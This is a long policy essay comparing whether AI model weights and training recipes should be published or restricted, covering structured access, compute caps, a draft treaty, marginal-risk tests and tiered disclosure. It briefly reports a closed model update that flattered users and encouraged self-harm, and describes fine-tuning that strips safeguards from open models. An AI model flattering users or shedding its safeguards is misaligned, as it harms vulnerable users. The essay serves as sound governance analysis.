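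That barrier protects against someone repeating a pretraining run but does little against cheap post-training such as the Apertus charter stage. Fine-tuning also takes only modest skill. Seger and colleagues thought a graduate course in machine learning would be enough, though experience helps when a run goes wrong. The premise is therefore most convincing in a narrower form, that a post-training recipe is about as dangerous as the best weights its reader can obtain. If the most capable models stay on their developers' servers, readers can apply the recipe only to weaker ones.

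Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. In that world, anyone with an open model could have become a frontier lab. Alexander finds the present less frightening because people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". SDPO's chemistry results show that this claim is too strong, though a small model's big gain on one test is still far short of what a frontier lab can do.

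Seger and colleagues support the premise of this case but do not conclude from it that weights should be controlled and methods left open. They warn that publishing well-tuned training settings could make an open model more capable and possibly more dangerous, and they want detailed standards for releasing each component, including code.

### Release is permanent, but only weights have a halfway option

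In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month and OpenAI could not recall. Publishing a corrected version wouldn't solve the problem because, as Seger and colleagues note, safety updates often remove an ability, so the people who most want it have a reason to keep the old copy. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, also stressed that developers cannot withdraw released weights, although he opposes a ban on open models and wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable ones.

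Neither weights nor methods can be withdrawn once published, so permanence alone doesn't distinguish them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, offers a better distinction. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the model without giving them the file. Instructions are harder to share in part, because a reader who knows enough to use them well usually knows enough to misuse them. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs worried its developers. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, and the rest couldn't use it at all.

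One of the better arguments for this approach is that a developer who withholds weights can still give the public most of the benefit by offering the model as a service, but if a researcher withholds a method, nobody else can use or check it. Shevlane, however, would normally withhold training code as well, because someone who can rerun the training can leave out the parts that make the model safe.

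### Why methods should stay public

Casper and colleagues argue for openness about "research, methods, and evaluations – not just weights". In the data filtering studies they review, several teams removed dangerous biology from a model's pretraining text and found that the model then knew much less about it, but filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. The results may conflict because the teams filtered differently, but outsiders have trouble finding out, since published model descriptions often omit how much data the developers removed or how much computing they used to filter it. With the full recipe, another group could repeat the filtering and find the cause.

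Outside checks have corrected some optimistic results. Developers of tamper-resistant training often reported that their safeguards survived hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods tested by other teams held for only several hundred steps. Such checks require a public method or model, preferably both.

Current practice is far from this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, one reported testing the model after hostile fine-tuning, and none described training meant to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, but others can't improve safeguards that haven't been described.

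Other groups support openness about training methods for broader reasons. The Open Source Initiative argues that weights alone show the result of training but not the steps behind it, which makes bias harder to trace and legal compliance harder to prove. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, complains that the top labs hold most of the knowledge of how to train these systems, which limits public debate. Neither group is asking for tighter control of weights in exchange.

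Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and they do not propose a general ban on open weights. Their argument is about the science of managing risk, so it applies well to alignment recipes and safety tests. It extends to capability recipes only where they are hard to separate from alignment recipes, as with SDPO.

### How structured access would work

Structured access, in Shevlane's sense, lets people use a model without possessing it. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or copying the model, which would let them remove the use controls.

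Both are easiest to apply when the model runs on the developer's computers. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses (extracting keywords), prohibited others (spam) and judged others case by case (writing social media posts). It could monitor what customers did, block those who broke the rules and change the rules later.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a developer might widen access in stages, starting each one only when the evidence supports it. The table combines those stages with the checks suggested by Shevlane and by Seger and colleagues.

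| Who | What they get | Through what | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders, such as firms that maintain widely used software | Answers, before the public | API | Vetting and monitoring; the developer can revoke access |
| Vetted defenders building protective tools | A version trained on their own data | Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus inspection of the training data |
| Approved safety researchers | A view of the model's internal workings | Research API, or an analysis program that the developer runs for them | Confidentiality agreements; ideally an independent body selects the researchers |
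| The public | Answers | Website or API | Login, usage rules, monitoring, limits on queries |
| Selected researchers who need the file | Weights | Gated download | Checks on identity, purpose and funding; a unique fingerprint in each copy |
| Everyone | Weights | Open download | Testing before release, none afterwards |

Not every model would reach the last row. Thinking Machines treats full release as something the evidence may or may not justify.

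Hosted fine-tuning is the stage that best fits a policy of open methods. Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets users supply their own data, loss functions and training loops. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reported that customers could use it to fine-tune the company's new Inkling model. A university group could therefore use a service like this to apply a published method, such as DPO, to weights it never holds. The provider could refuse a dataset of weapons instructions. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than answering prompts does, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights.

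Some research requires access to the weights themselves. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that when a model exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers should be able to download it. They point to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive genetic and health data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also suggest, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They acknowledge that applying the medical precedent to AI would take careful new design.

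Controlled access to weights is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, because weights can leak. Meta approved researchers case by case for access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights were public within a week. A fingerprint might identify who leaked a copy but could not undo the leak. Özcan and colleagues also warn that releasing training data and code together with weights makes it easier to retrain a model for harm. Someone who would publish the recipe and restrict the weights can accept this warning, because it concerns releasing them together.

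Critics of structured access object that it lets AI companies decide who may use an important technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that open release gives each person freedom to use a model, but no say in how others use it. That is a fair point about democracy, but it does little for a researcher whose application a company has rejected. Seger and colleagues warn that companies may favour friendly researchers, and suggest that a body representing several interests should handle applications. Without one, people looking for a model's faults would need permission from the company selling it.

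### If capable weights are already public

The main objection to this policy is that it may come too late. Controlling weights does nothing about a capable model that anyone can already download, and a government that leaves methods open gives up the only control it has left. Alexander estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling partly by saying that models with similar or greater capabilities in dangerous fields were already available.

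Better methods also weaken weight controls over time. MIRI (2024), a research institute focused on the dangers of advanced AI, expects improving hardware and algorithms to let more groups train models comparable to today's closed ones and then share them. For example, Seger and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but by late 2022 an equally powerful model would in theory have cost $450,000.

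A supporter of the policy can reply that weight controls are meant for the next model. A six-month delay is useful if defenders have the model during that time. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, so that they could prepare before such abilities spread. Restricting methods would do much less about models already released, because DPO, SDPO and ordinary fine-tuning are already public. It would also hinder outside researchers trying to make those models safer.

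The reply works well for alignment recipes, whose main ideas are already widely known. It is less convincing for a new method that would sharply improve any public model. Keeping such a method secret for six months could be as useful as keeping a model's weights secret for that long, but a rule that exempts all methods would not restrict it.

### The facts that decide it

Several factual questions determine how strong the case is:

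- **How far ahead is the model that a developer withholds?** The gap over the best downloadable model has to be wide enough, and last long enough, for defenders to use the time.
- **How much can a cheap recipe add to a public model?** Gains on narrow tests leave the case standing. A recipe that closed most of the gap to the frontier would undermine it.
- **Do new methods make safeguards much easier to remove?** If existing techniques already do this cheaply, withholding another one protects very little.
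- **Do outsiders' improvements reach the models people use?** The benefit of open methods is small if developers ignore what others find.
- **Can developers keep a hosted model's abilities from leaking?** Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If rivals can learn that much from a model's answers, locking up its weights buys less time than the case assumes.

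## The case for restricting some training methods too

Some people would restrict certain training methods as well, perhaps more tightly than weights, because a policy that exempts every method would also exempt one that sharply improved all public models.

Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's understanding. They want governments to be able to halt frontier development, for decades if necessary. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower can accept parts of the argument, but by their estimate, restricting research would prevent less harm and have the same drawbacks.

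### What a method can do that one model can't

A published method can improve many models, including future ones, and gains from different methods can multiply. If two methods each cut the computing power needed to a third, and their gains combine fully, using both cuts it to a ninth.

Permanence doesn't justify governing training methods more strictly than weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rated 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judged both continued progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. If methods need tighter control than weights, it must be because they have wider effects.

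Better training methods can also undermine other controls. Advanced chips are expensive, and only a few factories make them, so governments have some chance of tracking them. But limits on chips and on the size of training runs only work while dangerous models need a lot of computing power, and more efficient training keeps reducing how much they need.

### A tenfold gain under a compute limit

Let $C$ be the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and $A$ the efficiency of the best available methods, with today's set at 1. A simple measure of what the run can achieve is its effective compute, $E = A \times C$. If the law caps $C$ at a limit $L$, the most anyone can legally reach is $A \times L$. When a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the maximum becomes

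$$(10A) \times L = A \times (10L),$$

which is exactly what it would have been if the government had kept the old methods and raised the limit tenfold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. With a training method ten times as efficient, a legal run of that size would produce a model that used to require 10²⁵. Governments would have to cut the limit to 10²³ to restore its original effect.

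The new method would also make hidden training easier. The proposal lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, without monitoring. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With the tenfold method, it could get the same result in 73 days. To restore the two-year delay, inspectors would have to monitor any cluster larger than 1.6 H100s, or in practice, any machine with two.

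Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A tenfold reduction would take about 25 months at the slowest rate and less than seven at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could plan for a steady decline, but might get little warning of another such jump.

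The example assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, which often isn't true. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites evidence that many algorithmic advances help more as training runs grow. A method that gives a frontier lab a tenfold gain might give much less under a low compute cap. A compute limit would then stay useful for longer, though it would still become less effective over time.

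Post-training that needs little compute is harder to control with compute limits. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing power used in pretraining. Even if its chips had run at an H100's full rated speed, the Apertus charter stage would have used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Monitoring under the proposal starts at 10²², more than ten times as many. If somebody discovered a recipe for a dangerous skill that needed as little compute, a compute limit would not stop people from using it. Governments would have to control the recipe or the models it works on.

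Limiting researchers' access to chips would not prevent such discoveries either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett examined how much computing power was needed to develop the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half of them needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that only very tight caps on computing power would slow this research dramatically, and that governments would probably need legal restrictions as well. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers still need a lot of computing power to find out which ones matter.

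### The draft agreement

The proposal by Scher and colleagues takes the form of a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing power it needs;
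- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities. A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to stop "prohibited" research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as one precedent. They would check compliance with tools such as interviews, whistleblower protection and auditors inside high-risk organisations.

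The Research Controls division would belong to a technical body led by a director-general. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could immediately redraw the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. A longer change would need consensus on an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a lasting expansion of the restrictions, or a relaxation that scientists wanted.

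Article IV would add a second control on methods. Any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Developers could not use a new recipe at that scale until the technical body had added it to the list, even if its inventor had published it legally.

Further training of existing models would have its own cap of 10²³ operations. The continued pretraining of the 8B Apertus took nearly 2 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate, so the draft would have banned it. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using public weights, but they think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

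### Secrecy without a treaty

Governments and companies could restrict some methods without agreeing to a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include "algorithmic secrets" in their research agenda, meaning unpublished knowledge that makes training cheaper or gives models new abilities. They argue that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the riskiest ones, and suspect that companies neglect the security of these secrets even more than the security of weights. They also ask how rules, funding and social norms could discourage work on more efficient training at all.

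Barnett and Scher offer questions more than a policy. They ask which secrets matter most, what protecting them would cost and how anyone could respond to a leak. They suggest ranking secrets by "compute multiplier", the factor by which a method reduces the computing power needed for a given result. The hypothetical method above has a multiplier of ten. Ranking secrets this way would let a company guard a few very valuable methods and leave most research unrestricted.

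Researchers outside MIRI also worry about losing these secrets. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) included them among the assets that Chinese companies might obtain through hacking or insiders. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes several levels of protection. It leaves each organisation to decide which insights to protect by weighing their value and potential for misuse against the cost. Both works deal with protecting secrets that a company wants to keep, so they give little support to the claim that a government should stop a researcher who wants to publish.

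Secrecy would also help for only a limited time. Scher expects that if the leading groups stopped publishing and leaking their methods, everyone else would have to rely on open research, which is perhaps several months behind. That would slow a covert project at first but would not show that it had stopped making progress. Many of these secrets are hard to protect because they are small enough for one person to remember.

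### Voluntary silence among alignment researchers

Some organisations already withhold their own work for safety reasons. Conjecture, an AI safety company, is concerned that its alignment projects may produce insights into making AI more capable. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* labels every project secret, private or public. Staff can share secret projects only with named individuals and private ones only with selected groups, but can discuss public ones with anyone, using discretion. If asked directly, staff should say that they are withholding information and explain why, according to the company's *Information Hazard Policy*. Anthropic's stated policy was to share safety research and hold back capability research, but Conjecture expects the two to overlap.

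Others in the field argue that alignment researchers should publish very little. Far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so if both groups read the same useful paper, the larger group will probably get more from it. A method that makes models more helpful also makes them easier to sell, which attracts investment and speeds up development. A model that reliably does what its users ask will also help users who are building something dangerous. By this reasoning, researchers should publish a result only if it helps alignment more than capability, which would rule out most results.

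A milder rule compares each result with the rest of the field. Suppose AI research as a whole produces ten units of capability progress for every unit of alignment progress. A paper that adds two units of capability and one of alignment fails the strict test but improves the overall balance, so the milder rule favours publishing it. Nobody can measure these units, however. DPO, for example, made preference training much simpler both for people working on safety and for companies building better products, and it isn't obvious which group gained more.

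Many alignment researchers think both rules exaggerate the danger. Ideas that substantially improve capabilities are hard to find, and the field already has more untested ideas than it can use. It lacks evidence about which ones work. Fear of helping the wrong people can also stop newcomers from publishing, or even from thinking through a problem properly. This is a good argument for openness about early ideas. It is a weaker argument for publishing a complete recipe with code, settings and results, because that supplies the missing evidence.

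### Where alignment recipes would stand

The draft treaty has no general exemption for alignment research, although its purpose is to give people time to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues want the world to direct resources towards alignment in a later stage of their plan, but their commentary extends Article VIII's restrictions to advances in post-training algorithms. A new alignment method would apparently be legal if it did not improve general capabilities, but alignment training often does. The table shows how the draft would probably apply.

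| Activity | Probable treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Running the existing Apertus charter stage | Legal without notice, because the run is so small |
| Using a known alignment method in a run of 10²² to 10²³ operations on an existing model | Needs approval from inspectors, and the method must be on the approved list |
| Training for safety evaluations | The technical body may grant an exception |
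| Developing an alignment method that also makes general-purpose models much more capable | Restricted, but the text does not settle whether as controlled or prohibited research |
| Publishing that method | Illegal if the research is prohibited; unclear if it is controlled |

SDPO would be a difficult case. A regulator might have restricted it because of its chemistry results, and the Apertus team could not then have adapted it for the charter stage. If the regulator had allowed it, later research that changed only the charter or the judge's instructions would probably have raised no concern.

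Scher later suggested that authorities could review controlled research before publication. This would let them release useful alignment methods, but they would still have to decide which ones. Barnett and Scher's agenda does not treat alignment recipes separately either. Ranking methods by compute multiplier would probably leave the charter stage unrestricted, since that stage is meant to change a model's values, not to make training more efficient. Conjecture's policy would leave the decision to people inside the company, who know the work best but also have commercial interests.

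### Objections and replies

Restricting methods could slow the safety research that is supposed to justify the restrictions. The outside tests that exposed weaknesses in tamper-resistant training, for example, depended on access to methods or models. Barnett acknowledges that limits on algorithmic research would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks, but thinks this is probably worth it. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would give alignment researchers the years they need.

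That reply depends on the halt happening. If frontier training stops everywhere, slower alignment research does less damage, because nobody is building the systems it has to make safe. But if the leading companies keep advancing while researchers stop publishing, outsiders lose access to useful methods. A partial version of the policy could therefore be worse for safety than no policy, at least where it covers alignment recipes.

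Secret training methods would also concentrate knowledge by widening the gap between companies' internal systems and public ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes companies keeping systems well ahead of those they release, including an OpenAI model with gold-medal-level mathematical ability that the company planned to hold back for months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that developers with fewer resources could catch up much more slowly if progress became proprietary. Someone worried about terrorists would welcome that delay, but it would also hold back universities and small companies.

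Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their treaty would at least stop the leading companies from using what they know to train more powerful models. This defence does not work for secrecy alone, because those companies could still use their methods. Barnett and Scher recognise that protecting algorithmic secrets would also help an American government project to race for superintelligence, a plan they consider far too dangerous.

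Critics can also object that researchers would not know what was illegal, because Article VIII relies on words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically". Scher and colleagues would let researchers ask the Research Controls division, which could clarify the boundaries as the field changed. They hope the restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI, but concede that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it. Later work from MIRI has not made the boundary much clearer. Barnett does not specify an exact scope, and Scher deliberately leaves open which research to restrict.

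Vague rules would matter more because the penalties could be severe. Scher thinks they might include prison, and speculatively estimates that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. Fear of prosecution would probably also discourage some legal research that is close to what is banned, and much alignment training is very close to that boundary. Scher warns that governments could use the enforcement powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that even well-meaning officials could do unintended damage.

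A numerical threshold would be clearer. Governments could restrict only methods with a compute multiplier above three, for example, which would exempt most published recipes. But researchers often can't estimate the multiplier before running the experiments, and it may change with model size. The threshold would also miss a recipe that used little compute to give an existing model one dangerous skill without making general training more efficient.

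## The case for one test for both

Under a single test, whether a release consists of weights or a recipe, a regulator or developer would first ask what it adds to what people can already do. Either kind could be released freely if it added nothing dangerous, but might have to be delayed if it did.

People who accept this starting point still disagree about how much evidence a restriction needs and who should supply it. One camp would restrict almost nothing at publication and regulate harmful use instead. Another would sort releases into tiers and allow wider access to releases shown to be safer.

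### Marginal risk in six steps

The usual version of the test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but the marginal risk is small if a web search finds the same information. They adapted their procedure from threat modelling in computer security, and an assessor goes through it separately for each kind of misuse:

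1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3. If the comparison is with a closed model, check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
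5. Judge how easily defences could adapt, including by using open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and a company running a closed model would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person made it much easier for someone without skills. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so no one could realistically control their spread, though platforms could still remove the fine-tuned versions.

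The first verdict shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. After Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries two years later, somebody would have to repeat the assessment before relying on it.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about weights, but their steps also apply to recipes. Step 2 would cover the methods already published and the open models readers could apply them to. Step 4 would identify what a reader can now train that they couldn't before. The Apertus charter stage would probably score low on that step, since anyone who wants a model with bad values can already fine-tune one.

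A low score isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits and covers only risks that somebody has thought of. Applying the framework also showed how thin the evidence was in 2024. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse left out or only partly completed some of its steps.

### How the US government used it

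President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions that a risk must meet to count as marginal:

- It is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
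- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already public.

The third condition matters most for a policy that would restrict release, and it would suit recipes just as well.

NTIA found that current evidence could hardly show whether a risk met all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models after release, which helps establish the baseline but reveals little about the next model. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive after it is too late to impose one. Methods may be slightly easier to judge in advance, because their inventors can test them on several existing models, though not on future ones.

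NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (2024) concluded that the government should not restrict open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. It also warned against using marginal risk as an excuse, since the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one.

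More recent work uses the idea to decide how much checking a release needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models more capable than the best closed ones. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A comparison made at release can become outdated if later fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, so the framework recommends explicit triggers for a new evaluation.

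### Regulating use

On 24 July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they say closed models can also fail or be breached, that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

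They take much the same view of distillation, which they argue is a common training technique with many legitimate uses. They argue that governments should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial rules, not sweeping limits on the technique. This applies use-based regulation to methods. The law would punish someone for obtaining a rival's outputs illegally but leave everyone free to publish and use distillation recipes.

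Many signatories have a commercial interest in this, because they sell chips, rent out computing power or build products on other people's open models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the demand for demonstrated harm is a bigger problem. It works well for fraud or spam, where society can learn from early cases, but badly for a release that might help someone kill thousands of people, because the harm would be demonstrated only after those people had died.

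Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, offers a more careful version in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would give everyone from developer to user duties that match the decisions they control. A model's developer would answer for testing and release, and a site that distributes the model would answer for showing where it came from and checking its files. A company that builds the model into a product would answer for what it lets the model do, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. If an AI agent deletes a database, for example, somebody decided to let it do so without human approval.

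Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software, but now thinks cars are a better comparison. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to approve one by one. With cars, manufacturers certify that vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

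This approach arguably fits recipes better than weights. Whoever runs the training decides whether SDPO is used to teach a model a charter or chemistry. The inventor controls the documentation and the published code, but little else.

Use-based rules work only if the law can reach someone in the chain. A company that deploys a fine-tuned model can lose money or its licence to operate. A group that privately trains a model to help it make a weapon controls every step after publication, and the threat of a lawsuit will not stop it. Buytaert accepts this and would let a government block a release in rare cases. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country or channel. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that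 any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to do so eventually.

So even this camp applies a marginal-risk test at publication. It sets the bar very high and makes the government prove its case.

### Tiers of release

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it more openly. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and tests with experts in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could stay open. More capable ones would be available only to vetted researchers, or in a sandbox where researchers can experiment without obtaining the weights. Some models might never qualify for any tier.

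Özcan and colleagues' standard is stricter than marginal risk, as one of their examples shows. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open R1 model that month, and R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that such benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. But if R1 had been as dangerous as Opus 4, its release would have made releasing the weights of Opus 4 look less risky under the marginal test, while the standard of demonstrated safety would still have required both models to be closed.

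The proposal mainly concerns weights, though Özcan and colleagues want funders to study which parts of an AI system contribute most to real-world risk. *Beyond Release* offers a way to compare these parts. It separates release (whether something is available) from access (whether people can use it). Access depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the material is once someone has it.

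Open models can differ widely in how accessible they are. Even compressed, Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight H100 GPUs, which cost about $200,000, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. Recipes vary as much. Code that calls a company's private software libraries is largely useless to outsiders, whereas a tool with a simple interface can let people who could never implement a loss function from a paper fine-tune a model. A regulator who looked only at whether something was public would miss these differences. However, access can widen later without the developer's help if someone else compresses the model or builds an interface.

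### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026) proposes the most detailed scheme that covers both weights and methods, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Its four levels of disclosure are meant to let outsiders check a safety claim without necessarily giving everyone the capability behind it. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. The last column below, which is not part of Navaie's scheme, illustrates how the levels might apply to a training recipe.

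| Level | What researchers release | For a training recipe, perhaps |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of known uncertainties | Everything another group needs to repeat the training |
| L1: public with redactions | The same kinds of material, minus prompts, weights or attack details that would add capabilities; researchers record the reason | The algorithm and results, without the prompts that produced the largest gains |
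| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, shared with vetted outsiders who try to reproduce or break the result under agreed disclosure terms | Full code for two or three outside teams |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now; the material itself once risks fall or protections exist | A short notice now and the full recipe a year later |

A committee would decide on each restriction. It would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. Members would complete a form covering who could misuse the material, how likely and severe the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. They would sign a public log, and anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee. Researchers would need more evidence as the stakes rose. For early conceptual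 work, they would need only to label their guesses and disclose uncertainties and conflicts of interest. Claims that justify deploying a system would require the most evidence.

Navaie's form omits two questions that matter for marginal risk: what is already public, and how soon others will find the same thing. Without them, a committee could withhold a method that three other groups were about to publish. Level L3 might speed those groups up, since rivals who see a notice that a method works will know where to look. L2 needs outsiders willing to check results, and they seem to be scarce. In a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

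### Three invented releases

A simple calculation shows how one test can treat weights and recipes differently, and how much depends on the time before others catch up. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

Suppose a lab has three things it could publish: the weights of a strong model, an alignment recipe like the Apertus charter stage, and a self-improvement method that sharply raises the abilities of any open model. It can publish each one now or withhold it until somebody else publishes an equivalent, $T$ months later. After that, the lab's decision no longer matters much, so the calculation covers only the months in between. The value of withholding is

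$$V = (H - D) \times T - C$$

- $H$ is the expected harm per month from people who could newly do harm after publication.
- $D$ is what defenders would gain per month from open publication, beyond what they would get through restricted access.
- $C$ is the one-off cost of withholding, such as reviewing the work, securing it and vetting users.

Harms and gains are measured on the same arbitrary point scale. Each group that becomes able to do serious harm adds one point a month to $H$. A positive $V$ favours withholding.

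| | Weights | Alignment recipe | Self-improvement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups newly able to do serious harm | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Harm per month ($H$) | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Defenders' gain per month ($D$) | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Cost of withholding ($C$) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $V$ if others need two years | +258: withhold | −150: publish | +90: withhold |
| $V$ if others need three months | +6: withhold, barely | −45: publish | −15: publish |

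If others need two years to develop their own self-improvement method, the lab should withhold both the method and the weights. If they need only three months, it should publish the method, as it would the alignment recipe. Withholding the method prevents five points of net harm a month, so three months of withholding prevents 15 points, which is less than the 30 points lost by imposing the restriction. Withholding is worthwhile only if others need more than six months to develop the method, or more than two and a half months to develop the weights. The lab should publish the alignment recipe in either case, because defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

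Three months is plausible, given that SDPO and a close relative appeared a month apart. But $T$ should run until the people who might do harm can get an equivalent, so it doesn't end when a rival lab finds the method and keeps it secret.

The result for the method also depends on which models are public. Suppose a much stronger open model comes out, so that the method would now help 36 groups do serious harm instead of 12, while defenders gain no more than before. Withholding the method for three months is then worth 57 points, so the test again favors withholding it. A lab that had already published the method could no longer do so. A new method can likewise make old weights more dangerous. A single test can cover both kinds of release, but it must account for how they interact.

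### When small risks add up

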